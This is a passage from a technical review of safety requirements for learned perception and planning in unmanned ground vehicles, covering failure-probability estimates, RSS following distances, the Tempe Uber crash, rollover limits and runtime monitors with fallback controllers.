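| Cell | Weight | Failure probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing in daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Person standing at dusk | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
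| Person crouching at dusk | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

The model fails on 0.38% of inputs in use, and more than half of those failures come from the rarest cell. A test set with equal numbers of inputs from each cell would give a failure rate of 7%. If the tractor moves to a depot where the cell weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure rate in use rises to 2.4%.

To calculate the upper bound, suppose the engineers test 10,000 variations in each cell, and the standard errors of the weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005. The standard deviation of the total is then about 0.001, and the upper bound is 0.0059. About nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often people crouch at dusk, so watching the depot for longer would reduce the variance much more than running the model on more images.

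Dong and colleagues' results show that test accuracy can be very misleading. They trained two models on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer alters each training image with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the model, so that it learns to resist them. The ordinary model made fewer errors on the test set (8.5% against 16.3%) but had a much higher estimated failure probability (31.5% against 9.7%).

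These failure probabilities rest on the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. For photographs, that means random pixel noise of a fixed maximum strength, which poorly represents the effects of dusk, rain or a dirty lens. The probabilities are useful for comparing the two models under noise, but not for predicting how often either would fail on images from a real camera.

The published confidence bounds also need checking. In an example with two-number inputs, the estimate is 0.004891, the variance is 0.000004 and the 97.5% bound is 0.004899. The bound should be the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, which is about 0.009. The published bound instead matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance, as do the bounds for two similar examples. Either the variance column actually contains standard deviations, or the bounds are far too tight.

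### Five signs and a physical robot

The team also tried the method on a Jackal, a small wheeled unmanned ground vehicle, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. They trained the same type of detector twice on the same images, once normally and once adversarially. The table gives the average precision on test images, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across all detection thresholds.

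| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Parking | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Crossing | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean | 0.988 | 0.801 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability on CIFAR-10, on handwritten digits and for a simulated underwater vehicle. But Dong and colleagues concluded that it could make the Jackal's detector less reliable overall, because it reduced accuracy too much.

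*Minimum Safety Requirements for Machine Learning in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* loosely describes reliability as generalisation (how well the model handles new inputs) multiplied by robustness. If mean average precision is used as the measure of generalisation, the adversarially trained detector would have a reliability of 0.80 even with perfect robustness. The normal detector would match that if it stayed correct on 81% of disturbed images.

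The adversarially trained detector also scored only 0.81 on its own training images, so it had not learned the signs properly. A larger network or milder pixel changes might have avoided the problem. This result comes from one robot with one type of detector, so adversarial training may not be harmful in general, but a developer cannot assume it is harmless.

A requirement such as "the model shall withstand pixel changes of up to 5%" is therefore not a safe default. A developer could meet it with a detector that recognises fewer signs, and the average across sign classes would not show that recognition of one-way signs had fallen most. It would be better to limit the failure probability under the operational profile, set a separate minimum for each class that matters for safety, and test robustness against disturbances the vehicle will meet, such as dust and low sun. The developer could then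 use adversarial training to meet the requirement, or drop the training if it reduces accuracy too much.

### Testing the assumptions

The confidence bound depends on the errors in different cells being independent, so that they partly cancel. In the three-cell example, the upper bound would rise only from 0.0059 to 0.0066 if all the errors went in the same direction. But the effect grows with the number of cells. With a grid of 250 by 250 equally uncertain cells, as in one of the team's examples, the standard deviation would be 250 times as large as it would be with independent errors. Dong and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is hard to justify and keep it mainly because it makes the mathematics manageable.

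Shared errors are likely in cells that contain no recorded data. The team has no correct labels for these cells, so it uses the majority vote of the model's own answers. If the model consistently mistakes crouching people for crates in some region, the vote treats "crate" as the correct label and the estimate doesn't count the mistake. The team acknowledges that the majority answer can't be assumed correct in regions where the model performs very badly, and suggests paying people to label them.

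The definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, which video frames are not. Dong and colleagues deal with this by counting only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to see. With λ = 0.0038, a tractor that meets 20 people an hour would make about 0.08 first-sight errors an hour, or one every 13 hours. Most would do no harm, because later images give the model more chances to identify the person correctly. Dong and colleagues leave those later images to a separate analysis of tracking, which they have not developed. First sightings aren't fully independent either, since ten workers on the same shift may wear the same unfamiliar style of jacket.

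The operational profile is probably the weakest input. The method assumes that the recorded data represent real use, but balanced training sets do not represent it. Developers can reweight such data using expert knowledge or records from similar vehicles. They can also record new data, which need no labels for this purpose. For example, a depot operator could put cameras on its manned tractors for a few months before buying unmanned ones. People may behave differently around a tractor with no driver, so developers should keep updating the profile after deployment.

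The 3/n rule also limits how much longer recording can help. A situation that never appears in 10,000 independent recordings may still make up 0.03% of use. If the model always fails in that situation, those failures add 3 × 10⁻⁴ to λ, nearly a tenth of the total in the three-cell example. The team can therefore use the method to compare models and find weak cells, but not to establish very low failure rates from a modest number of recordings. The limit is tighter for images because there are far too many cells to test. The team tests only a sample of small regions around recorded images, so the estimate leaves out inputs unlike any in the data.

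### From single images to the whole vehicle

A classifier's failure probability does not account for how the controller reacts to errors. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) analyses perception and control together, then checks whether the result still applies in a new environment.

They divide the vehicle's possible states, such as position and speed, into tiles. In each tile, they measure how often the vision system makes errors of different sizes and put a confidence interval around each frequency. They combine these intervals with the known controller and the laws of motion to map what can happen next from each tile. A program called a model checker then finds the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and calculates the lowest chance that the vehicle completes its task safely.

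The team collects data from the new environment and calculates the probability that the new error frequencies fall inside the old intervals. This lets the team make statements such as "with 75% confidence, the vehicle is safe on at least 90% of runs". Widening the intervals raises the confidence, because they are more likely to contain the new frequencies, but it lowers the guaranteed safety, because they also allow for more bad outcomes.

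The team tested this on two simulated systems. In one, an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed success on at least 58% of runs, and the agent succeeded in all 1,000 trials in each of four data sets, so the guarantee was correct but very cautious. It also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, halving the tiles' width raised the guaranteed safety from 0.036 to 0.9998.

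The check for new environments gave confidence values of 0.65 to 0.78 when nothing had changed. It gave a value of zero in each of ten changed environments where the agent succeeded on about half of its runs or fewer. The team left out smaller changes because it could not tell whether they counted as new environments. Developers most need help with these smaller changes, because a vehicle that fails half the time is easy to notice without the check.

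In the other system, a simulated car estimated its position from noisy images and had to climb a hill. The team reports a guaranteed success rate of 0.9991 from two starting points, but at both the car is already close to the top and moving at or near full speed.

The confidence value for a new environment is the median over all tiles, so almost half of them may fit worse than the value suggests. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Their formal guarantee applies only to the strictest version of the check. For an unmanned vehicle, the tiles with little data may include the rare moments when a person is close, so a developer should report those tiles separately and collect more data for them.

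The other obstacle is size, which the team names as its main limitation. The hill-climbing car has only two state variables, but it needs 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions between states. An off-road carrier also has a heading, a slope, a load and changing grip. With ten values for each of these four, the grid would grow to about ten million tiles. At the 100 images per tile that the team used for the car, the developer would need about a billion images.

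## Requirements on learned driving decisions

Engineers can check a detector against a labelled image because a person is either there or not, but they have no single correct answer to check a planner against. When a pallet lies in a yard tractor's path, the tractor can stop or steer around it on either side, and all three options may be safe. A requirement to match what a human driver did would therefore reject safe manoeuvres.

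A planner's actions also change what the vehicle sees next. If a tractor steers half a metre too far left, its next image differs from the one in the recording and may be unlike anything in the training data. Other road users react to the vehicle as well. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that, for this reason, developers cannot validate planning on recorded data, though they can validate sensing that way. It also argues against relying on simulators instead, because a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate almost perfectly may still be wrong about the next version. The new planner might, once in 100 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion.

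### Outcomes, rules and rewards

Developers can set limits on what happens, on the path the planner chooses, or on the way they train it. For the yard tractor, the three kinds of requirement might read:

- Outcome: the tractor hits a person less than once in a million hours.
- Rule: the tractor never drives faster than it can stop within the ground it can see is clear.
- Reward: during training, a collision always costs more than the time a risky manoeuvre could save.

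An outcome limit matches the safety goal and leaves the planner free to choose how to meet it. But it takes very long to test, and it does not distinguish unavoidable crashes from careless ones. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates the two by replaying a simulated conflict with a model driver in place of the tested vehicle, while the other vehicle moves exactly as before. If the model driver avoids the crash, the tested vehicle should have avoided it too. The main model driver represents the careful human driver described in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. It only brakes along the recorded path, so the replay does not show whether steering would have helped. To use this method off-road, a developer would first have to define what a careful driver does on surfaces such as mud.

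Testers can check a rule throughout every drive without waiting for a crash, but the rule protects people only while its assumptions hold.

Reward conditions apply to planners trained by reinforcement learning. Such a planner tries actions, usually in simulation, and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The reward determines how much safety the planner will trade for progress. For example, each second saved might earn 1 point and each collision lose 1,000. A manoeuvre that saves two seconds but causes a collision once in 1,000 attempts would then gain 2 points and lose 1 on average, so training would encourage it. *UniSTPA* (2025), a hazard analysis of a driving system built around a single learned model, lists a similar fault, in which training overemphasises fast cruising relative to safe merging.

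The collision penalty would have to be at least 20 million points to discourage every two-second saving with a collision risk above one in 10 million. But the planner would need tens of millions of attempts to encounter such a collision even a few times, so it might never learn to avoid it. A reward condition is therefore a useful check on the training process, but it cannot replace tests of the trained planner.

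### A safe following distance

The best-known rule for driving decisions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. A car boxed in on a highway cannot stop others from hitting it, so RSS aims to ensure that the vehicle never causes an accident, not that it is never in one. It formalises five common-sense rules:

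1. A vehicle must not run into the one in front.
2. It must leave other vehicles enough room when it moves into their lane.
3. It must not insist on its right of way when others fail to yield.
4. It must take extra care where it cannot see far.
5. It must prevent any accident that it can prevent without causing a different one.

For the first rule, RSS defines the smallest safe gap between a rear vehicle at speed v_r and a front vehicle at speed v_f:

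d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the least braking it will then apply, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The table applies the formula to two vehicles at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

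| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel at the present speed during the response time | 5.00 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra travel if the rear vehicle is still accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) | Rear vehicle's braking distance, from 11 m/s | 15.13 m |
| − v_f² / (2 b_max) | Front vehicle's braking distance, which adds room | −6.25 m |
| d | Smallest safe gap | 14.1 m |

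When the gap falls below 14.1 metres, the rear vehicle must start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle that always does this never hits the one in front, provided that the front vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, to confirm that the rule is safe for driving in a line.

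*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a contract on the behavior of a vehicle, which is treated as a black box. The contract therefore applies to a neural network as well as to hand-written code, and a breach can trigger a backup controller.

The result depends heavily on the chosen values. With no limit on how hard the front vehicle might brake, the rear vehicle must treat it as already stationary, and the safe gap grows to 20.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. Response time matters especially when the computing happens outside the vehicle, a case that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) addresses. If the network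 connection raises the response time from 0.5 to 1 second, the safe gap in the example rises to 22.8 metres.

### Wrong positions and speeds

The proof assumes that the vehicle measures the gap and speeds correctly. Suppose the perception system measures a gap of 14.1 metres when the real gap is 11.1 metres, so the planner treats the situation as safe. If the front vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear vehicle reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule allows, the rear vehicle hits the front vehicle at 4.9 m/s (18 km/h), even though its planner obeyed the rule throughout.

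Speed errors have a similar effect. If the front vehicle is moving at 8 m/s and perception reports 10, the calculated gap is more than 2 metres too short. A large position error can be worse, because it can amount to a miss and a false alarm at once, as *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) explains. The planner receives no detection where the vehicle really is and a false one somewhere else. If the false detection is in the next lane, the planner may never apply the following distance.

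*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which favours RSS, suggests adding a margin to the distance to allow for small sensor errors. In the example, a margin of 3 metres would have prevented the crash. The paper also proposes counting only sensing failures that stop the vehicle from complying with RSS, so missing an object 50 metres off the road would not count. This is reasonable on a highway, but when a vehicle drives off-road, people and animals can approach from any side, so fewer misses are clearly harmless.

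*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test based on the same reasoning. Testers work out which actions RSS permits in the scene as the vehicle perceives it, then check that each one is also safe in the true scene. An error of 3 metres fails this test when the gap is 11 metres but passes when it is 50. This is a better requirement than a fixed limit on position error because the allowed error depends on the danger. Testers need an accurate record of the true scene, so they can use the test on a test track but not in service.

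To estimate a crash rate from perception errors, engineers also need to know how often an error coincides with a dangerous situation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that these situations differ by type of error. A false alarm is dangerous when somebody is following closely, whereas a miss is dangerous when an obstacle is ahead. A driverless tractor in an empty yard at night faces neither situation, so developers need separate estimates for each type of error and each operating site.

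### Better brakes, ice and slopes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the RSS formula for following distance can miss a collision that happens while both vehicles are still braking, because it compares only where they come to rest. Intel, which was then using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, funded the project.

The formula can give too small a gap when the rear vehicle has the better brakes. If the two braking values in the example are swapped, the formula gives a safe gap of only 0.3 metres. But during the response time the front vehicle slows while the rear one speeds up, and the gap shrinks by almost 1.9 metres before their speeds match. The original proof covers only cases where the front vehicle can brake harder, but a light unmanned vehicle behind a loaded truck may well be able to brake harder than the truck. Koopman and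 colleagues add a term that corrects the formula.

Their broader objection is that nobody knows the true braking values, which change with tyres, worn or wet brakes, ice and slopes, sometimes during a single stop. For two cars at 25 m/s on good roads, they calculate a safe gap of about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, the gap is more than 700 metres. A vehicle that always assumed the worst conditions would be useless, but if it assumes typical conditions instead, its safety proof no longer holds.

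The proposal is to divide the ODD into many small parts, each with its own limits on grip and slope, and to prove the following distance separately in each. The vehicle may still fail to recognise which part it is in, but developers can test for this specifically by measuring how often it overestimates its grip.

Off the road, that test is probably more important than the formula. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a vehicle can brake at about 3.9 m/s² on level ground but only 2.2 m/s² down a 10-degree slope, which increases the safe gap in the example from about 14 to 27 metres. The following distance remains useful for a convoy of military carriers. But a field robot meets people more often than vehicles ahead in a lane, and avoiding blame is not enough for a robot working among people.

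### The Tempe crash and the link to perception

The Uber crash in Tempe shows how a planner can go wrong even when the sensors have detected a person. This table, from the NTSB report, lists the system's labels for the woman and its predictions of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
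| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The pedestrian moved more than a metre sideways every second at walking pace, so the system had enough measurements to detect that she was crossing. It could not use them because it discarded her tracking history each time it changed her label. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

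Simulations support the emphasis on tracking. In the pedestrian tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, safety fell as tracking errors became more frequent, while the size of the position error made little difference.

The system did not alert the operator when it began its one-second pause before emergency braking. Removing this pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. The car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s², and about 40 metres to stop. The earlier figure of 27 metres assumes full braking at once. If the car had started braking without the pause, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after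 the crash, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

These details imply several requirements on the link between perception and planning:

1. A change of label must not erase an object's measured positions and speeds.
2. The planner must predict an unidentified object's path from its movement, and may not assume that it is stationary.
3. While the label is uncertain, the planner must allow for the paths of every plausible label, including a person crossing anywhere.
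4. The time from first detection to the start of braking must have a limit that includes any pause for confirmation. In Tempe, the limit would have been about 3.5 seconds.
5. If the vehicle cannot avoid a collision, it must still brake as hard as it can, without limits meant for comfort.

Developers can test the first three on recordings by randomly changing the labels and checking that the predicted paths stay plausible. They can write the pass criterion as a pattern over a whole drive, using the approach of Salay and colleagues. One of their patterns covers drives in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres at least 30% of the time. A similar pattern could cover drives in which an object's label changes three times in a second.

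The fourth requirement also reveals a conflict between teams. Uber had added the pause because it was concerned about false alarms. If planners may add delays to compensate for a poor detector, the limits on missed detections no longer provide the protection the safety engineers intended. The false alarm limit must therefore be strict enough that the planner can act on a detection at once.

Uber later made changes that cover most of this list. It kept the tracking history, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, removed the pause and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation tested only the case the engineers had studied most closely. Uber also found no increase in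 false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which the car doesn't need to detect objects as far ahead.

Uber's fleet had driven the same 11-mile loop about 50,000 times without revealing the problem in time. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on it. Because the operators were there to take over when necessary, a trip without a crash was little evidence of how well the planner worked. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own automatic emergency brake, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

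### Rollover at high speed

A vehicle can obey every rule about obstacles and still roll over on rough ground. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with an explicit limit to prevent rollovers. It simulates about 200,000 possible steering sequences for the next four seconds and picks the one with the best score. This planner is not learned, but the limit applies to the vehicle's motion, so a developer could impose it on a learned planner too.

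To prevent rollover, planners commonly limit sideways acceleration or require every wheel to stay on the ground. Baxter and colleagues prove that such a limit can be useless on loose soil with the simple vehicle model these planners use. Their vehicle, a light military buggy, tips on flat ground at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², which the tyres can only produce if the friction coefficient is at least 0.51. The coefficient at the test site was about 0.4, so in the planner's model the tyres would always slide before the buggy tipped. No planned manoeuvre could therefore exceed the limit, but a bump or rut could still roll the buggy.

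Their replacement is the energy stability margin, U = M g Δh, where M is the vehicle's mass, g is gravity and Δh is how much higher the centre of mass would have to rise before the vehicle tips over. U must stay positive, but a wheel may briefly leave the ground while it does. Based on the published dimensions, the buggy has a margin of about 2,400 joules on level ground and about 250 joules at a roll angle of 30 degrees, and it tips at about 44 degrees.

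A large enough penalty can make a safety limit outrank other aims. The planner adds 5 units for each second of travel and a million units for each second spent exactly at the rollover limit, so one second at the limit counts as much as about 55 hours of travel. The rollover penalty begins shortly before the limit.

The team compared this planner with one that used the simpler vehicle model and the sideways acceleration limit, in 9,900 simulated trials on three routes at speeds from 5 to 10 m/s. The new planner had fewer rollovers wherever the difference exceeded the statistical uncertainty. It also reached the goal without a rollover or collision more often in 52% of the comparisons and less often in 8%. Both planners often failed at the highest speeds. Success did not always fall as speed rose, so a developer who tests only the top speed may miss a lower speed at which the planner performs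 worse.

The 48 physical trials, at 4 to 5.5 m/s, are much weaker evidence. The new planner succeeded in all 24 of its trials and the older one in 23 of 24. In the failed trial, the vehicle slid towards some trees and the safety driver took over. No vehicle rolled over with either planner, so these trials do not show directly that the new limit prevents rollovers. With 24 successes, the new planner's true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

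The planner also had an accurate map in advance, which an unmanned vehicle in service may lack, and it did not allow for uncertainty about grip. It controlled only the steering, at a fixed speed, so it could not slow down for a dangerous stretch. For a learned planner, a developer should keep the energy limit, let the planner choose its speed, and add a requirement on perception. The older planner used terrain that the team had smoothed over about one vehicle length, but the new one needed detail down to the size of a wheel. The terrain sensor must supply that detail far enough ahead for the vehicle to slow down.

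### One network from camera to steering

Some developers replace the chain of perception, prediction and planning with a single neural network, an approach called end-to-end driving. Safety engineers then have no separate detector whose recall they can measure.

The British company Wayve builds such a system and co-wrote *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* with the University of Warwick (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides the safety argument by stage of development instead of by component, and splits each stage into people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, each with its own evidence to check. A complete argument has at least 150 parts. The paper presents three, covering the requirements documents, the people who run the tests, and the methods for monitoring vehicles in service. For example, the evidence that the testers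 are suitable is their CVs and a check of their competence. Such evidence can show that a company works carefully, but none of the three parts gives a figure for how often the network chooses an unsafe path.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements on the behaviour of SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images and also takes spoken-style instructions such as "turn left". SimLingo must reject dangerous instructions and accept safe ones, and the paper breaks these goals down by situation, such as intersections, overtaking and reversing. The safety argument covers SimLingo only in a simulator. The approach would suit a yard tractor that takes orders from depot staff, but the tractor would still need reliable perception. To reject 99.9% of orders to reverse towards a person, it must detect the person in at least 99.9% of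 those cases, unless it also refuses many safe orders.

A separate timing requirement must set a deadline for every response, because a limit on the average response time can hide individual failures. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested language models in vehicle control, with a sample of 30. Some set-ups responded quickly enough on average, but occasional very slow responses and refusals to act undermined the safety argument.

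Whether end-to-end models can meet component-level requirements depends partly on what counts as the component. Sceptics can point out that the methods in earlier sections need a visible boundary between perception and planning. Without one, engineers cannot assign each a share of the tolerable accident rate. They also cannot require the network to keep an object's history when its label changes, because the network may have no labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot rely on standards alone, because there is a lack of validated standards for such systems.

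Supporters of end-to-end networks can treat the whole network as one component and set requirements on the path it produces, such as a following distance, an energy margin and a response deadline. *UniSTPA* also derives requirements for an end-to-end system, and adds separate checks on the quality of its perception and the plausibility of its path. A single network avoids hand-written interfaces like the one that erased the tracking history in Tempe, but it may lose track of an object for reasons that nobody can inspect.

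Engineers can write such requirements, but showing that a network meets them is much harder. In the yard tractor example, perception and planning together may cause at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. A developer would need 5 million failure-free hours to show that a single network meets this limit. If an independent laser scanner can also stop the tractor and misses one person in a hundred, 50,000 failure-free hours would be enough, which 100 tractors running nonstop would complete in three weeks. A buyer of an unmanned vehicle with an end-to-end model should therefore insist on a separate means of stopping it. This helps only where stopping is safe and the scanner can recognise the danger, so it would not help a vehicle that is already sliding sideways down a slope.

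## Runtime monitors and safe fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the vehicle while it works and can trigger a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or calling a remote operator. The laser scanner that can stop the yard tractor by itself is a simple example. Developers add a monitor when the model cannot meet its requirement alone. The monitor has to detect the problem early enough, and the fallback has to leave the vehicle safer than it was. A requirement on the monitor's detection rate does not cover how early it detects problems or whether the fallback makes the vehicle safer.

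### The time available

Detection, switching and the fallback manoeuvre must together take less time than is left before harm. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, likewise asks for monitors that trigger before safety margins run out, after allowing for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. When the fallback is a stop, the stopping distance must be shorter than the distance d to the danger:

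v (t_detect + t_switch) + v² / (2a) < d

As before, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The table applies this to a vehicle at 5 m/s with a person standing 10 metres ahead. The camera takes ten images a second and switching takes 0.1 seconds.

| Images before the monitor reacts | Braking | Distance needed | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m/s² | 5.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 5 | 3 m/s² | 7.2 m | 2.8 m |
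| 10 | 3 m/s² | 9.7 m | 0.3 m |
| 5 | 1 m/s² (mud) | 15.5 m | None, 5.5 m short |

Developers let a monitor wait for several images because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. At ten images a second, a monitor checks 36,000 images an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per image produces 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift. If a real danger arises once in 100 hours, the monitor raises 360 false alarms for each real danger.

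Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate to about one every 2,800 hours if false alarms were independent, but they tend to come in runs, as misses do.

The formula must use the longest detection time, not the average. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, found that very few papers on such detectors report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. The worst case can be much longer than the average. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, measured 10,000 control cycles in which a neural network balanced a pendulum. The round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, against a deadline of 4 milliseconds.

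### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks for inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors compare simple properties of the image, such as brightness. Others try to rebuild the image. SMIRK's autoencoder did this, and missed the construction worker as a result. Still others check whether the model's internal values resemble those it produced in training. Inputs may become unlike the training data suddenly, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or slowly, as when crops grow up around a field robot.

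Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous. Hodge and colleagues repeat an example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes many networks highly uncertain, although the color does not affect whether the robot will hit anything.

Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs, and a monitor that detects only unfamiliar ones will miss those mistakes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts all others. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. The team argues that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches.

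In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three runtime monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked that the aircraft was within the permitted approach path. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. With all three monitors, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of the images. But the monitors also rejected correct results on 31.1% of the images, or about 39% of the network's correct results.

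These figures look less impressive beside a monitor that rejects images at random, which would remove the same share of errors as of images.

| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance. The comparison slightly undervalues the approach-path monitor, because an aircraft outside its permitted path should not rely on the network even when the network is right. The image-property monitor did better on many of the deliberately damaged images, and rejected every one with strong defocus blur or strong noise. But on images with a medium "frosted" blur, it removed only 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images. A field robot with frost or dried mud on its lens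 could plausibly produce similar images. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

A requirement for a runtime monitor should state the share of dangerous errors it must catch and the share of good images it may reject. The developer should measure both on images from the vehicle's surroundings.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check tests whether the model's output makes sense, regardless of the input. For example, a person cannot be four metres tall, move at 40 m/s or vanish in open ground from one image to the next. Dario and colleagues class plausibility checks as consistency checks and note that they depend heavily on the application and on expert knowledge.

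A check for changing labels might have helped in Tempe. The system changed the woman's label 5.2 seconds before impact and again at 4.2 seconds. A rule that flags two label changes within two seconds would have fired with about 80 metres to go, when the car needed about 40 metres to stop. Nobody has published how often that rule would have fired for harmless objects on the same route, so it may have been unusable.

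A developer can also run several perception models and compare their outputs. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), one monitor checks for disagreement between models and excludes the inconsistent ones. When a second monitor detects an unfamiliar scene, it switches the vehicle to a perception path that uses no AI and records the scene for retraining.

None of these checks catches a consistent mistake. A detector that always misses crouching workers produces steady output, and several models trained on similar data may all miss them.

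*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that corrects the perceived state using data on the size of past perception errors. The vehicle was safe in all 54 simulated driving scenarios with perfect perception, but in only 9 with the learned model. The correction kept those 9 safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the perception error fell outside the range estimated from past errors, so the correction, like the learned model, was limited by its data.

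### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor watches the vehicle and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that puts most of the verification work on the simple controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The learned controller can then stay unverified, but the safety argument has to cover the other three components.

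The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose simple controller only brakes, so it must take over while the braking distance is still shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Because the monitor checks at intervals, the switching threshold needs a margin for what can change between checks, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. At 5 m/s and ten checks a second, the vehicle travels half a metre between checks, so the margin must be at least that large.

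Moving obstacles complicate the rule. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a monitor that calculates everywhere the vehicle could reach in the next few moments and switches to the fallback if that area overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted area. The prediction assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. This is reasonable for a car over a short time, but a person can turn round in one step. For people, a developer should use a circle, because someone who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within two metres a second later.

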